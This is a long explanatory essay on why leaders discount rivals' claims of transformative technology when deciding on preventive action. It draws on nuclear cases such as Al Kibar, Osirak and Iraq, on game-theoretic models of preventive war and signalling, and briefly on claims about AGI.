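# Why Leaders Discount Rivals' Claims of Transformative Technology When Deciding Whether to Act Preventively

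## What does it mean to discount a rival's claim, and what would acting on it involve?

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly finished nuclear reactor at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria. American intelligence officers had studied much the same evidence as the Israelis and agreed that the building was a reactor, but President George W. Bush had declined Israel's request that the United States bomb it, according to Zenko, in *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*.

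A government learns or is told that a rival will soon have a technology that would upset the balance of power. It can act now and accept some losses, or wait and risk facing a stronger opponent. The technology is usually a weapon, but not always. Levy notes in *Preventive War* that Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 partly because Japanese leaders feared what the finished trans-Siberian railway would allow Russia to do in East Asia. Leaders sometimes go to war over such news and sometimes dismiss it, and the reason for the difference is not obvious.

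### Terms

A *transformative-technology claim* is a statement by a state, company or intelligence source that someone has, or will soon have, a technology that could shift the balance of power. A *power shift* is a change in what each side could expect to win in a war, and therefore in what each can demand in peace. A new weapon can cause a power shift even if nobody fires it.

To *discount* a claim is to give it less weight in a decision than it would deserve if it were literally true. Discounting is not necessarily a mistake, since some claims are false. A leader may also accept that a rival's device exists but discount the claim because they doubt that the device will change much or that anything useful can be done about it.

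*Preventive action* is costly action taken now to stop or slow a rival's future gain in power. Levy distinguishes it from *preemption* by motive. A state preempts when it expects an imminent attack and wants the advantage of moving first, and it acts preventively when it sees a more distant danger and would rather fight now than later from a weaker position. A preemptive war may be legal, but a merely preventive one usually is not, as the political scientist Karl Mueller points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). People often use "preemptive" for both. Zenko, for example, writes of Bush's worry about "another preemptive attack on a Muslim country", although Syria had not yet loaded its reactor with fuel, so an attack would have been preventive.

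Scholars disagree about how broadly to define prevention. Levy reserves the term "preventive war" for military responses to military threats. Levy grants that covert action, rearmament and alliances can serve the same aim, but argues that grouping them all together makes it harder to work out what causes what. Mueller prefers a looser definition that includes cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as missile strikes, but not the tools of normal peaceful competition. A still broader definition, which includes export controls, better suits a question about whether leaders believe a claim. A leader who cuts off a rival's supply of machine parts has plainly given the claim some weight, yet an observer who looked only for the use of force would conclude that this leader had done nothing. But under the broader definition nearly any unfriendly policy can pass for prevention, so one has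 to check the motive in each case.

### From watching to war

The least demanding response is to watch. American analysts monitored the "enigmatic" building at Al Kibar from 2005, about two years before Israeli photographs showed them what was inside.

Racing and copying cost more. A government can try to build the same technology faster, or let the rival go first and copy the results. Mueller's chapter raises the possibility that China's leaders would rather follow American AI developers closely, and spy on them, than try to stop them. Export controls are more hostile because they aim to slow the rival's progress. The state forbids its firms to sell the parts, machines or materials the rival needs. The exporter loses trade, and the rival gains a reason to make the goods at home.

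Covert sabotage is even riskier. In 1944 saboteurs sank a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water, a reactor material, to Germany, and in the early 1960s American options against China's nuclear plants included sending Taiwanese saboteurs, as Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. A limited strike is meant to destroy a particular facility and go no further, but the victim may escalate. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the best-known example. War is the most expensive response. American leaders used public fear of an Iraqi bomb as a primary argument for invading Iraq in 2003.

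This rough ordering matches the risk of open conflict better than it matches cost. A technology race can cost far more than an air raid, and some of the harsher methods are also cheap. Mueller notes that certain attacks on AI targets would need very little investment, and that an attacker who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation. Diplomacy can accompany almost any of these steps. After refusing to bomb the Syrian reactor, Bush meant to expose it at the United Nations and press Syria to dismantle it.

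### Four judgements

Before choosing among these responses a leader has to settle, or guess at, four things:

1. Is the capability real?
2. Is it close?
3. Would it be decisive, in the sense of changing what the rival could win or demand?
4. Would counteraction work, at a bearable price?

Each case depends on what the leader believes. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy traced the motive for preventive war to leaders' perceptions that their state was losing ground. He argued that the strength of this motive depends on how fast they expect the decline to be, how far behind they expect to end up, and how likely they think a later war is. The case for preventive action requires a yes to all four questions, and a leader can discount the claim by answering no to any of them.

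Most people think first of whether the capability is real, and leaders can believe that it is without having proof. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American officials told reporters that they had high confidence that a building in Syria was a reactor but low confidence that it served a weapons programme. They said that "low" described the amount of evidence. They had told Bush that they believed the reactor was for weapons, but they had found no plant nearby for extracting plutonium and no work on a warhead. Bush wanted more than their belief before attacking a sovereign state.

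The case for preventive action depends partly on how soon a rival will have the capability. A distant danger leaves time for less drastic remedies, whereas a rapid shift, as Levy observes, leaves a declining state little time to arm, find allies or come to terms. But a rival that already has the weapon can hit back with it. Fuhrmann lists several governments that considered attacking the nuclear plants of a nuclear-armed state, including the Soviet Union during its 1969 border crisis with China. Only Iraq did so, firing Scud missiles towards Israel's Dimona plant during the 1991 Gulf War, and it missed.

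Whether a technology would be decisive depends on who owns it as well as on what it does. Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons, yet Israel never raided Algerian plants, and Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the absence of any major war between the two countries. How long the advantage would last matters too. British leaders in the mid-1930s were deeply worried about German air power, so they are very unlikely to have thought German rearmament was a bluff. But they expected Germany's advantage to be temporary, and Levy treats that expectation as the critical factor behind appeasement.

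According to Levy, a leader considering a limited strike should also ask how likely and how damaging a response would be, whether the strike would really set the rival back, and how soon the rival could rebuild. If the rival could rebuild within a few years, the raid may not be worth the risk. The number of sites matters too. Iraq and Syria each had one crucial plant when Israel attacked them, while Fuhrmann, writing in the early 2010s, named six Iranian sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy. A strike can also do political damage. Bush wrote in a memoir that the air force could have destroyed the Syrian reactor easily, but that bombing without warning would create "severe blowback".

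Leaders can misjudge the consequences of acting as easily as a rival's capability. Michael Hayden, then CIA director, expected Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to answer an American strike with all-out war. When Israel struck instead, Assad did not retaliate, and Ynetnews quotes Hayden later admitting that the CIA's analysts had been wrong.

Inaction is therefore poor evidence of disbelief. If a leader thinks each of the four questions has an 80% chance of a yes, assuming a yes to the ones before it, the chance of four yeses is only about 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). That leader may reasonably wait without having dismissed anything. An outsider who sees only the waiting cannot tell this leader from one who thought the claim was nonsense. Action is also ambiguous, because a government that wants a war for other reasons may cite a claim it only half believes.

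### Two ways to be wrong

A *false negative* is the dismissal of a real capability, and a *false positive* is belief in one that does not exist. American assessments of Iraq included both errors within about a decade. Some Iraqi nuclear facilities survived the 1991 Gulf War untouched, partly because American planners did not know that they existed or where they were. In 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction. Hayden judged Assad's capability correctly but misjudged the consequences, so his mistake was neither kind of error.

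A government that demands more proof will believe in fewer threats that don't exist, but real ones will surprise it more often. The officials who examined the Syrian photographs still had the Iraq mistake in mind, and Bush told them, "Gotta be secret, and gotta be sure."

It can take many years to find out who was right. In 2008 a reporter asked where Syria would have got uranium for the reactor, and the American officials had no answer that they could share. Eighteen years later, after Assad's fall, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, established that Syria had also hidden a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store, as ABC News reported in *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). They found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, mostly reactor fuel, according to Murphy (2026). In *Assad-era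 Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, Liechtenstein (2026) quotes the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, calling the reactor's design "very efficient" at making material for nuclear weapons. These findings largely confirm what American officials had believed on thin evidence, although Syria would still have had more work to do to turn that material into a bomb.

### Who makes the claim

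How much weight a claim deserves depends on who makes it. A government may boast of a new weapon to frighten its rivals, or deny one it has, as Assad denied the reactor. Scientists can often judge whether a device is possible but may know little about a foreign programme's progress. Company executives know their own product better than any outsider does, but they may gain from persuading investors, customers, regulators and possible recruits, whether or not the claim is true.

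A spy's information is something the rival meant to hide, which removes one motive for deception, but sources and go-betweens have interests of their own. The Israeli officials who brought photographs of Al Kibar to Washington served a government that wanted the Americans to bomb the site. American analysts therefore matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls against satellite images before they accepted that the photographs showed the same building.

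### Why the question now concerns AI

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. Definitions vary. Most contributors to Kreps and colleagues have in mind a system that does valuable work at or above human level, over a general range of tasks and with some autonomy. Mueller adds the capacity for autonomous self-improvement, which is why enthusiasts expect explosive economic growth. A foreign government therefore learns much less from a company's announcement of AGI in the weaker sense than from an announcement of AGI in Mueller's sense.

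The question now arises for AI because executives of private firms say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near, and because advocates expect so much of it. Mueller sorts the hoped-for powers into overwhelming offensive military and cyber power, defences that would make a state invulnerable even to nuclear attack, explosive growth, and the ability to manipulate an adversary's political system. A state with all of these would have a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the same volume, thinks this unlikely. He argues that a nuclear state that hides and disperses its forces properly could still retaliate, so AGI would give its owner only limited leverage over that state.

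The contributors also disagreed on timing. In September 2025 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, forecast that AI would be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027, whereas Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s. Mueller thinks the risk of attack depends less on which of them is right than on what national leaders believe.

### A hypothesis that is hard to test

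That leaders discount such claims is a hypothesis, and the Iraq war of 2003 is hard to reconcile with it as a general rule. It is also hard to test. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states struck, or seriously considered striking, another state's nuclear facilities. They found that fear of what the rival might do with the bomb drove attacks, and that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attacks in the way earlier scholars had supposed. Fuhrmann's survey is slightly at odds with this, since it gives fear of the consequences as one reason the United States did not attack Chinese and North Korean plants. Perhaps that fear settles some individual decisions but does not predict much across all the cases.

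The larger difficulty for the hypothesis about discounting is that it concerns leaders who are missing from that collection. Every government in it had already taken the threat seriously enough to consider an attack, so a leader who dismissed the first report and never asked for a plan does not appear. In an article for Good Authority, the researchers described their cases of restraint as "all known instances" of serious consideration. Historians eventually read some of the memoranda that officials write when weighing an attack, but officials who never consider one leave almost no record.

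People also tend to remember the warnings that leaders ignored and that came true, and to forget the ignored warnings that came to nothing, so the surviving stories probably make disbelief look more foolish than it was. Wars over weapons that did not exist are memorable as well, and they push the impression the other way. For a fairer test, a researcher would start from the claims rather than the attacks, listing the serious claims that reached a government over some period and following each one through the four judgements to see where leaders discounted it. Such a list would be hard to compile, because many of the claims arrived in secret and some of the people who dismissed them never wrote down why.

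## How sure must a leader be before a preventive attack makes sense?

The four judgements fit, roughly, into one test. A leader should attack only if

p × d × s × L > C

Here p is the chance that the rival's capability is real, d the chance that a real capability would be decisive, and s the chance that an attack would stop it. L is the loss the leader's state would suffer if the rival kept a decisive capability, and C is the loss it would suffer by attacking. The left-hand side is the expected loss that an attack would prevent. How close the capability is also matters, mainly because it determines whether the leader can safely wait.

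As an illustration, suppose d and s are both 0.5 and L is 100. The left-hand side is then 25 × p. If an attack costs 5, it makes sense once p passes 0.2, so attacking can make sense even if the leader thinks the claim is probably false. If it costs 40, p would have to exceed 1.6, which is impossible, so the leader would have no reason to attack even if certain that the weapon exists.

The table gives the value of p that a leader would need at several costs, with s at 0.5 and L at 100 throughout.

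| Cost of attack | p needed if d = 0.5 | p needed if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 0.2 | above 0.1 |
| 20 | above 0.8 | above 0.4 |
| 40 | impossible (1.6) | above 0.8 |
| 60 | impossible (2.4) | impossible (1.2) |

Once C is greater than d × s × L, better evidence that the claim is true will not change the decision on whether to attack. The right-hand column shows an exception. A leader who has ruled out an attack at a cost of 40 may have to reconsider if convinced that the technology is bound to be decisive. Arguments about what a weapon would do can therefore matter more than arguments about whether it exists.

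Belief also still matters for milder responses. Suppose export controls carry a loss of 1 and have a one-in-ten chance of stopping the rival. With d at 0.5, they are worthwhile once p passes 0.2, the same threshold as for the low-loss attack. So a leader might impose controls on suspicion and never seriously consider bombing, however good the intelligence became.

The cost of an attack, C, depends heavily on who is attacking whom. *Unfair fights*, a study of nascent nuclear capability and preventive conflict, argues that preventive conflict is more likely when the initial gap in power is larger, partly because the costs of war vary with that gap. This argument contradicts scholars' long-held view that a rising state is in an especially dangerous position when it is about to catch up with its rival. C can also rise with p, since a rival that certainly has the weapon can retaliate with it.

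### Why a stronger rival is costly even in peace

In the standard theory of preventive war, L is mostly the worse bargain that a weakened state has to accept, rather than the damage from a future attack by the rival.

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be some division of the disputed goods that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's 1995 explanation of why wars still happen, as summarised in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017), was that bargaining can fail for three reasons. The states may be unable to divide the thing in dispute, they may have different information about each other's strength or preferences, or they may be unable to commit to a deal that both would like.

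An invented example illustrates the third failure. Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 100 this year and 300 over all later years. If they go to war, A has a 60% chance of winning, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 10 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 × 400 − 10 = 230 to A and 150 to B. If they instead split the 400 into 240 for A and 160 for B, each is better off by 10 because they avoid the losses from fighting. As long as the odds stay the same, neither has a reason to reopen the deal by force.

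Now suppose that B will have a new weapon next year, which will cut A's chance of winning to 20%. B could then expect 0.8 × 300 − 10 = 230 from a war over the later years, so it will accept no less than that in peace, which leaves A at most 70. Even if B gives up the whole 100 this year, A ends up with only 170, less than the 230 it expects from fighting now. So A attacks, although both states would prefer the split of 240 and 160 to war. B would promise to honour that split, but once it has the weapon nothing will make it keep the promise. This is the commitment problem, which Robert Powell set out in general form in articles of 2004 and 2006.

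The declining state in this example "fears the peace it will have to accept", in Fearon's words (quoted in Bas and Coe 2012, *Arms Diffusion and War*). It does not expect to be attacked. Bas and Coe add that fear of a later war can matter too. Earlier models left this fear out because they assumed that power would always shift towards the same state, but new weapons can spread first to one side and then to the other.

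In Bas and Coe's model, nobody knows whether or when the weapon will reach the other side, and war becomes more likely when the expected shift in power is large, likely and durable. One of their cases is the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand, where Maori tribes that had just acquired guns tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. Bas and Coe argue that the armed tribes were acting preventively. A treaty could not have helped, because tribes got their muskets from whichever European ships happened to land nearby, and nobody could foresee or stop the landings. Concessions could not have helped either, because any large enough to make up for such an important weapon might have threatened the survival of the tribe that made them.

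States in this model act on the shift in power they expect, which may differ from the one that occurs. A government can attack to stop a weapon that would never have arrived, or stay at peace and face one sooner than it expected. Bas and Coe think the second error helps explain why Truman did not use force to protect the American nuclear monopoly.

### When the rival chooses whether to build

So far the new weapon's arrival has been treated as a matter of chance. Debs and Monteiro (2014) object in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid power shifts come from a decision to arm. Economic growth usually shifts power more slowly and causes less alarm. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, gives the example of Japan and West Germany, whose economies gained on America's in the 1980s without Washington ever treating them as a security threat.

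A state that starts a nuclear programme may need years to produce a weapon, and a stronger enemy can attack in the meantime. If the enemy can see every decision to arm, the threat of attack is enough to deter the state from arming, so there is no war. Kocher concludes that the commitment problem, as usually described, never causes a war when the rising state's power comes from military investment that others can fully observe.

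In Debs and Monteiro's basic game, a state can build in secret. It privately decides whether to pay for a military programme, and if it does, its enemy finds proof with some fixed probability. The enemy never finds proof of a programme that doesn't exist, so proof is conclusive, but a lack of proof could mean either that there is no programme or that it is hidden. The enemy then either makes a peaceful offer or goes to war before the programme can produce results.

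If the gain in power is worth less than the programme costs, the target doesn't build. If the gain exceeds the programme's cost but is smaller than the cost of a preventive war, the target builds and the enemy tolerates it. War is a risk only when the gain exceeds both costs. Even then, there is peace if detection is good enough, because the target's chance of escaping notice is too low for the expected gain to justify the programme's cost.

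If detection is too weak for that, neither side can follow a predictable policy. If the target always built, the enemy would always find it worth attacking, so the target would do better not to build. But if the target never built, the enemy would never attack without proof, and the target would be tempted to build. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the target sometimes builds and the enemy sometimes attacks without proof.

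To illustrate with their formulas, suppose the gain is 50, the programme costs 10, war costs 20, and the chance of detection is 50%. The target then builds 57% of the time, and the enemy attacks 60% of the time when it finds nothing. War breaks out in 71% of games, and in 36% of those wars the target was building nothing. If the chance of detection rises to 70%, the share of wars that are mistaken falls to 16%, and at 80% there are no wars.

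This game is closely related to the threshold test. After finding nothing, the enemy in the first example thinks there is a 40% chance that the target is building, which equals the cost of war divided by the gain (20/50). The target builds just often enough that its enemy does equally well by attacking or not attacking. In the simple test, the leader estimated p as a fact about the world, but here p depends on how ready the rival thinks the leader is to attack.

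That dependence produces Debs and Monteiro's most surprising result, that the more effective preventive wars are, the more often they hit states that are not arming. An effective war here is one that stops the target from trying again for a long time. Its cost is spread over more years, which affects the formulas much as a lower cost would. If the cost in the example falls from 20 to 10, the enemy is willing to attack at a suspicion of only 20%. The target responds by building less often, 33% of the time, but the enemy still attacks 60% of the time when it finds nothing. That rate depends only on what it takes to make the target hesitate, and the target's gain and costs haven't changed. As a result, 60% of the wars are now mistaken.

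Instead of attacking, a declining state can offer its rival concessions not to build. Debs and Monteiro found that when their game runs over many periods, concessions do not always solve the problem, even between very patient states. The more the declining state must concede each year, the more attractive it becomes to fight one war and stop conceding. Spaniel (2019) is more hopeful. In Spaniel's model, a credible threat of war deters the rising state, and a very expensive programme is not worth building even without that threat. Between these cases, the declining state makes concessions that both sides want to keep. In later work, Bas and Coe found that states can reach a nonproliferation deal only if damaging conflict would otherwise follow. A deal is most likely when the programme is rudimentary or nearly finished, and a rival that expects a generous late offer will turn down an early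 one.

### Acting on a spy system that makes mistakes

Jelnov and colleagues let the target prove its innocence by opening its facilities to inspection, an option it lacks in Debs and Monteiro's game. Some regimes lose little from inspection, but others would lose so much standing that they would rather be bombed, and the attacker doesn't know which type it faces. It relies on an intelligence system that reports "bomb" or "no bomb" and is right with a known probability. A strike always destroys the bomb, so s is 1. The attacker's worst outcome is leaving a real bomb alone, which is worse than a needless strike.

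If the target badly wants the bomb, poor intelligence makes the attacker less cautious. The attacker knows that the target is more tempted to build when the spies watching it are unreliable, so it suspects that the target has built one. Below a certain accuracy, the attacker always attacks when its spies report a bomb and sometimes attacks when they report none. Above that accuracy, it never attacks when they report none, and it may hold back even when they report a bomb, because the target is then so unlikely to build that there is a serious chance the report is a false alarm.

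In Jelnov and colleagues' worked example, the intelligence system is right 80% of the time and the attacker strikes in 73% of all games. When a regime that refuses inspection has not built a bomb, and the intelligence correctly reports this, the attacker still strikes 37.5% of the time. Jelnov and colleagues call this finding disturbing and compare it to Saddam Hussein's position before the 2003 invasion. But on their numbers such a strike happens in about 5% of games, and roughly nine attacks in ten hit a real bomb. The attacker strikes so often mostly because the regimes it faces usually are building one.

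With 90% accuracy in the same formulas, the chance that the target builds drops from 74% to 11%, and the chance of an attack drops from 73% to 18%. Even the target is better off, so Jelnov and colleagues suggest that it might gain by leaking information to its enemy's spies.

In both games, doubt makes attack more likely, at least over some range. This is a problem for the idea that leaders who are unsure of a claim will discount it. An uncertain leader may have good reason to strike on weak evidence if the rival could be hiding something and the leader would lose little by attacking. However, neither game lets the attacker wait to find out more, which in real cases is often the main alternative to attacking.

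### The value of waiting

In the first example, d and s are 0.5, L is 100 and an attack costs 5. If p is also 0.5, attacking now brings an expected gain of 12.5 − 5 = 7.5, so it passes the test. But if an agent or a satellite will reveal in a year whether the capability is real, and an attack will still be possible then, the leader can wait and attack only if the claim proves true. The expected gain from waiting is 0.5 × (25 − 5) = 10, so waiting is better even though p is well above the threshold.

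In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk of losing the chance to attack while gathering more evidence is below 25%. If the leader is already 90% sure, even a 3% risk is too much, because there is so little left to learn. Asking for more evidence may therefore stop being sensible after only a slight rise in confidence.

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model the choice of whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme. The programme has two stages, and progress through each depends on luck as well as effort. In each period, the observing state may learn which stage the programme has reached. If it learns that the rival is in the second stage, close to a bomb, it attacks. If it learns that the rival is still in the first, its suspicion falls and then starts to build again. If it learns nothing, its suspicion grows until at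 some point it may attack without knowing which stage the rival is in.

Years without news of a rival's bomb are alarming if the final stage of development is slow, but fairly reassuring if it is quick. Suppose a rival has a 20% chance each year of finishing the first of two stages and a 10% chance of finishing the second. In the model, the chance that it has reached the second stage is then 18% after one year without news, 43% after three and 59% after five. If the yearly chances are instead 10% for the first stage and 40% for the second, the chance that it has reached the second stage never rises above 17%. This is because a rival that had finished the harder first stage would probably have finished the bomb by now, and the model assumes that everyone would know.

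In this model, chance can lead to two bad outcomes. The rival may finish the bomb before the observer learns how far it has got, or the observer may lose patience and attack while the rival is still in the first stage, which Bas and Coe define as a mistaken war. Mistaken wars are more common when the power shift is larger or an attack would bring the observer smaller losses, because the observer then loses patience sooner. Better monitoring makes them rarer, but it can also help the rival get the bomb, because the observer waits longer after each reassuring report.

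Opportunities to attack close for reasons that have little to do with the rival's technical progress. Eisenstadt's *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program* (March 2025) reported that many Israelis saw Iran's weakness at the time as a unique opportunity for a strike. Just Security's *Why War, Why Now* adds that Israel saw its window closing as Iran rebuilt its stock of ballistic missiles. In terms of the test, C was low and about to rise, which was a reason to act soon even if p had not changed. A state that stays on the verge of a bomb also affects its enemy's cost. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), a study of Iran, points out that such a state may deter enemies who fear that pressure would make it finish the weapon, but may also invite a preventive attack.

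### Do leaders reason like this?

Leaders presumably don't multiply probabilities before ordering an air strike, and in at least one famous case the leader doesn't seem to have weighed them even roughly. Before Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, the head of Israeli military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, argued for continuing to seek a nonmilitary solution because Iraq needed five to ten years to produce the material for a bomb. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Prime Minister Menachem Begin went with the worst-case estimate of one to two years. Even a rough weighing of the probabilities would have taken both estimates into account.

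One can defend the test by saying that Begin thought an Iraqi bomb might destroy Israel. If L is large enough, even a small chance of the short timeline justifies the raid, and worst-case thinking and careful calculation lead to the same order. But nobody can observe how large a leader thinks L is, so this defence can make almost any single attack fit the test. Researchers can check the test only across many cases, by looking at whether attacks become more common when p rises or C falls.

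In their study of the history of nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe counted a programme as near success if the low end of the estimated time to a bomb was four years or less. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises their results from 219 cases. A preventive attack followed in about 6% of the cases near success and in 1.9% of the others. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near.

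That is reasonable evidence that leaders pay attention to how close a rival is to success. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because those rates imply at most about thirteen attacks in the data, and coding a few cases differently would change the ratio. No attack occurred in about 94% of the near-success cases, as one would expect if C is usually too high.

For most programmes, Bas and Coe had only American intelligence estimates, which they also used for other potential attackers. They had no estimate for Iraq before 1981 or Syria before 2007, and assumed that no potential attacker thought either programme was near success, since neither country had finished a suitable reactor. Israel bombed the reactors in both countries. If Begin really did believe that Iraq was one or two years from a bomb, the Iraqi case is miscoded, and the link between perceived closeness and attack is stronger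 than the published figures imply. But both reactors were nearly complete and had no fuel in them, so Israel may have been concerned less with when a bomb would arrive than with destroying each reactor while that was still convenient.

A more damaging objection is that the Bush administration may not have been uncertain about Iraq. A comment posted under Kocher's article quotes the political scientist David Lake, who replied to Debs and Monteiro that everyone in the administration, and nearly everyone outside it, was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. If so, those officials were not weighing a probability, and a theory in which doubt leads to war misdescribes their thinking. The theory can still explain why Iraq could not prove its innocence, but it explains little about how the officials became so sure, which is a matter of psychology and evidence that none of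 these games covers. *War and Chance* (2019), a book on assessing uncertainty in international politics, argues that analysts can put probabilities on such judgements coherently and usefully. But that is advice on how officials should reason, and the book acknowledges that scepticism about probabilities is widespread.

The objection weakens the exact thresholds much more than the point about severe consequences. Probably no leader can distinguish a 15% chance from a 25% chance reliably enough for a threshold of 20% to guide the decision. But a leader who thinks an attack would start a nuclear war will rule it out without any calculation, whether the rival's claim seems doubtful or certain.

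## Why is a rival's own announcement weak evidence?

The threshold test takes p, the chance that a rival's capability is real, as given. Often the first public news of the capability comes from the rival itself, in a speech or a press release. How much this announcement should raise p depends on how likely the rival would have been to make it if the claim were false.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much an announcement should change a leader's belief. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a working weapon. A rival that had it would announce it 90% of the time, and one that didn't would make the same announcement 60% of the time, because boasting is easy and sometimes useful. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 100 would have the weapon and 90 of those would announce it, while 540 of the 900 without it would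 also announce it. Only 90 of the 630 announcements would be true, so hearing one should raise the leader's belief from 10% to about 14%.

Suppose instead that the rival tests the weapon where outsiders can watch. A rival with the weapon has an 80% chance of doing this, and a rival without it has a 2% chance of staging a convincing fake. Among 100 rivals with the weapon and 900 without it, that gives 80 real tests and 18 fakes, so after seeing a test the leader should be about 82% confident that the rival has the weapon. In the earlier example, an attack costing 5 made sense once p passed 20%. The test would raise p far above that threshold, while the announcement would leave it below.

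The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely it is to come from a rival with the weapon than from one without it. That ratio is 1.5 for the announcement and 40 for the test. Nearly all rivals with the weapon announce it, but the announcement is weak evidence because most rivals without the weapon claim to have it too. The test is good evidence only while it is hard to fake. If a rival without the weapon had a 0.2 chance of staging a test, belief that the rival has the weapon would reach only 31% after one.

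### Cheap talk

A statement is *cheap talk* if it is as easy to make when false as when true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, whose response affects them both. The receiver knows what the sender wants and allows for it. In equilibrium, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and the receiver learns more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

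Suppose a rival's weapons programme has a score from 0 (nothing) to 1 (a finished weapon), and its enemy considers every score equally likely. The enemy wants its level of caution to match the true score, while the rival wants the enemy's caution to be 0.1 higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the level it wants. If the enemy believed exact figures, the rival would inflate them, so the enemy ignores them. The most the rival can credibly convey is whether its score is below or above 0.3, and the enemy responds with caution of 0.15 or 0.65. A rival at exactly 0.3 wants caution of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so rivals below 0.3 prefer the lower response, rivals above it prefer the higher one, and none gains by lying. If the rival wants to inflate the enemy's caution by 0.25 or more, the enemy learns nothing from the announcement. Hostile states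 are probably close to this case.

Some announcements are riskier than they seem. Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, points out that a threat can cause a breach in relations well beyond the issue in dispute, so a state that makes the threat anyway reveals something about how serious it is. The same reasoning might extend to claims about weapons. A boast that could provoke an attack is more dangerous for a state with no weapon to retaliate with, so bluffers should be less likely to make one.

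That holds only if the bluffer wants to avoid an attack. In *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018) add a "provocateur" to their earlier inspection game, a regime that has built no bomb and would welcome a strike because an unjustified attack would win it support at home and abroad. They think Saddam Hussein's conduct before the 2003 invasion is consistent with this. In the new game, the attacker may strike even when near-perfect intelligence correctly reports that there is no bomb, because it takes a refusal of inspection as a sign that the regime is an ordinary one that has built a bomb. In the earlier game, good enough intelligence ruled out such a strike.

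### Costly signals and indices

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how people with private information can convince others that it is true. If study is harder for less able workers, employers can take a degree as evidence that its holder is able, even if the course taught nothing useful. A *costly signal* like this works because the people it is meant to exclude would not find it worth sending.

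*National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014), a set of lecture notes, gives a military example. A challenger gains 10 if the defender gives way. Escalating, for instance by mobilising troops, lowers a tough challenger's payoff by 5 and a weak one's by 11. The weak challenger would end up at −1 even if its bluff succeeded, so it never escalates, and a defender who sees escalation can safely conclude that the challenger is tough. If escalating lowers the weak challenger's payoff by only 7, a successful bluff leaves it with 3, and bluffing becomes worthwhile. To rule out bluffing, a signal therefore has to take more from the bluffer than the bluff could win, and spending a lot of money is not enough if the prize is larger.

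Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by taking an expensive step in advance, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that will bring punishment at home if they back down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. He acknowledged that real leaders sometimes do, and left the reason as a puzzle.

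Most of this theory concerns resolve, meaning willingness to fight, which a state cannot demonstrate directly. It can, however, demonstrate a capability by using it in front of witnesses. For example, no amount of spending on a bluff would let a state fly a long-range missile it cannot build.

The political scientist Robert Jervis made a related distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which Snyder's *Robert Jervis* describes as the origin of the modern pair of cheap talk and costly signals. Jervis contrasted *signals*, which an actor can send easily, with *indices*, which are too difficult to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. The match with the modern terms is only rough, since an index need not be costly or intended for anyone. Assad's denial that Syria had a reactor was a signal, while the photographs from inside the building were an index that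 he would have preferred nobody saw.

Indices can mislead too. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, retells the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Soviet and American warships in the Cold War. Soviet designers crowded missiles, guns and antennae onto the upper decks, in plain view, while American designers put missiles in silos inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked more formidable, although the American technology was far superior. Demonstrations also need interpreting. After North Korea tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, outside observers first judged the test a success. According to Jelnov and colleagues, some later called it a failure because a Japanese television station happened to film the re-entry vehicle breaking up.

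### Reasons to boast and reasons to hide

The 0.6 chance that a rival without the weapon would announce it anyway reflects several motives. A state that seems stronger can ask for more in a bargain, so Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) counts the incentive to misrepresent private information about strength among the causes of war. A boast may deter an attack, as Nikita Khrushchev hoped his missile claims would in the late 1950s. It may also be aimed at a domestic audience. Jelnov and colleagues think that Kim Jong Un's proclamations about North Korean weapons serve partly to shore up support in a country with a miserable economy. A military service or design bureau may want a larger budget. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that a state can also reveal part of a new system so that competitors waste money defending against something they only half understand.

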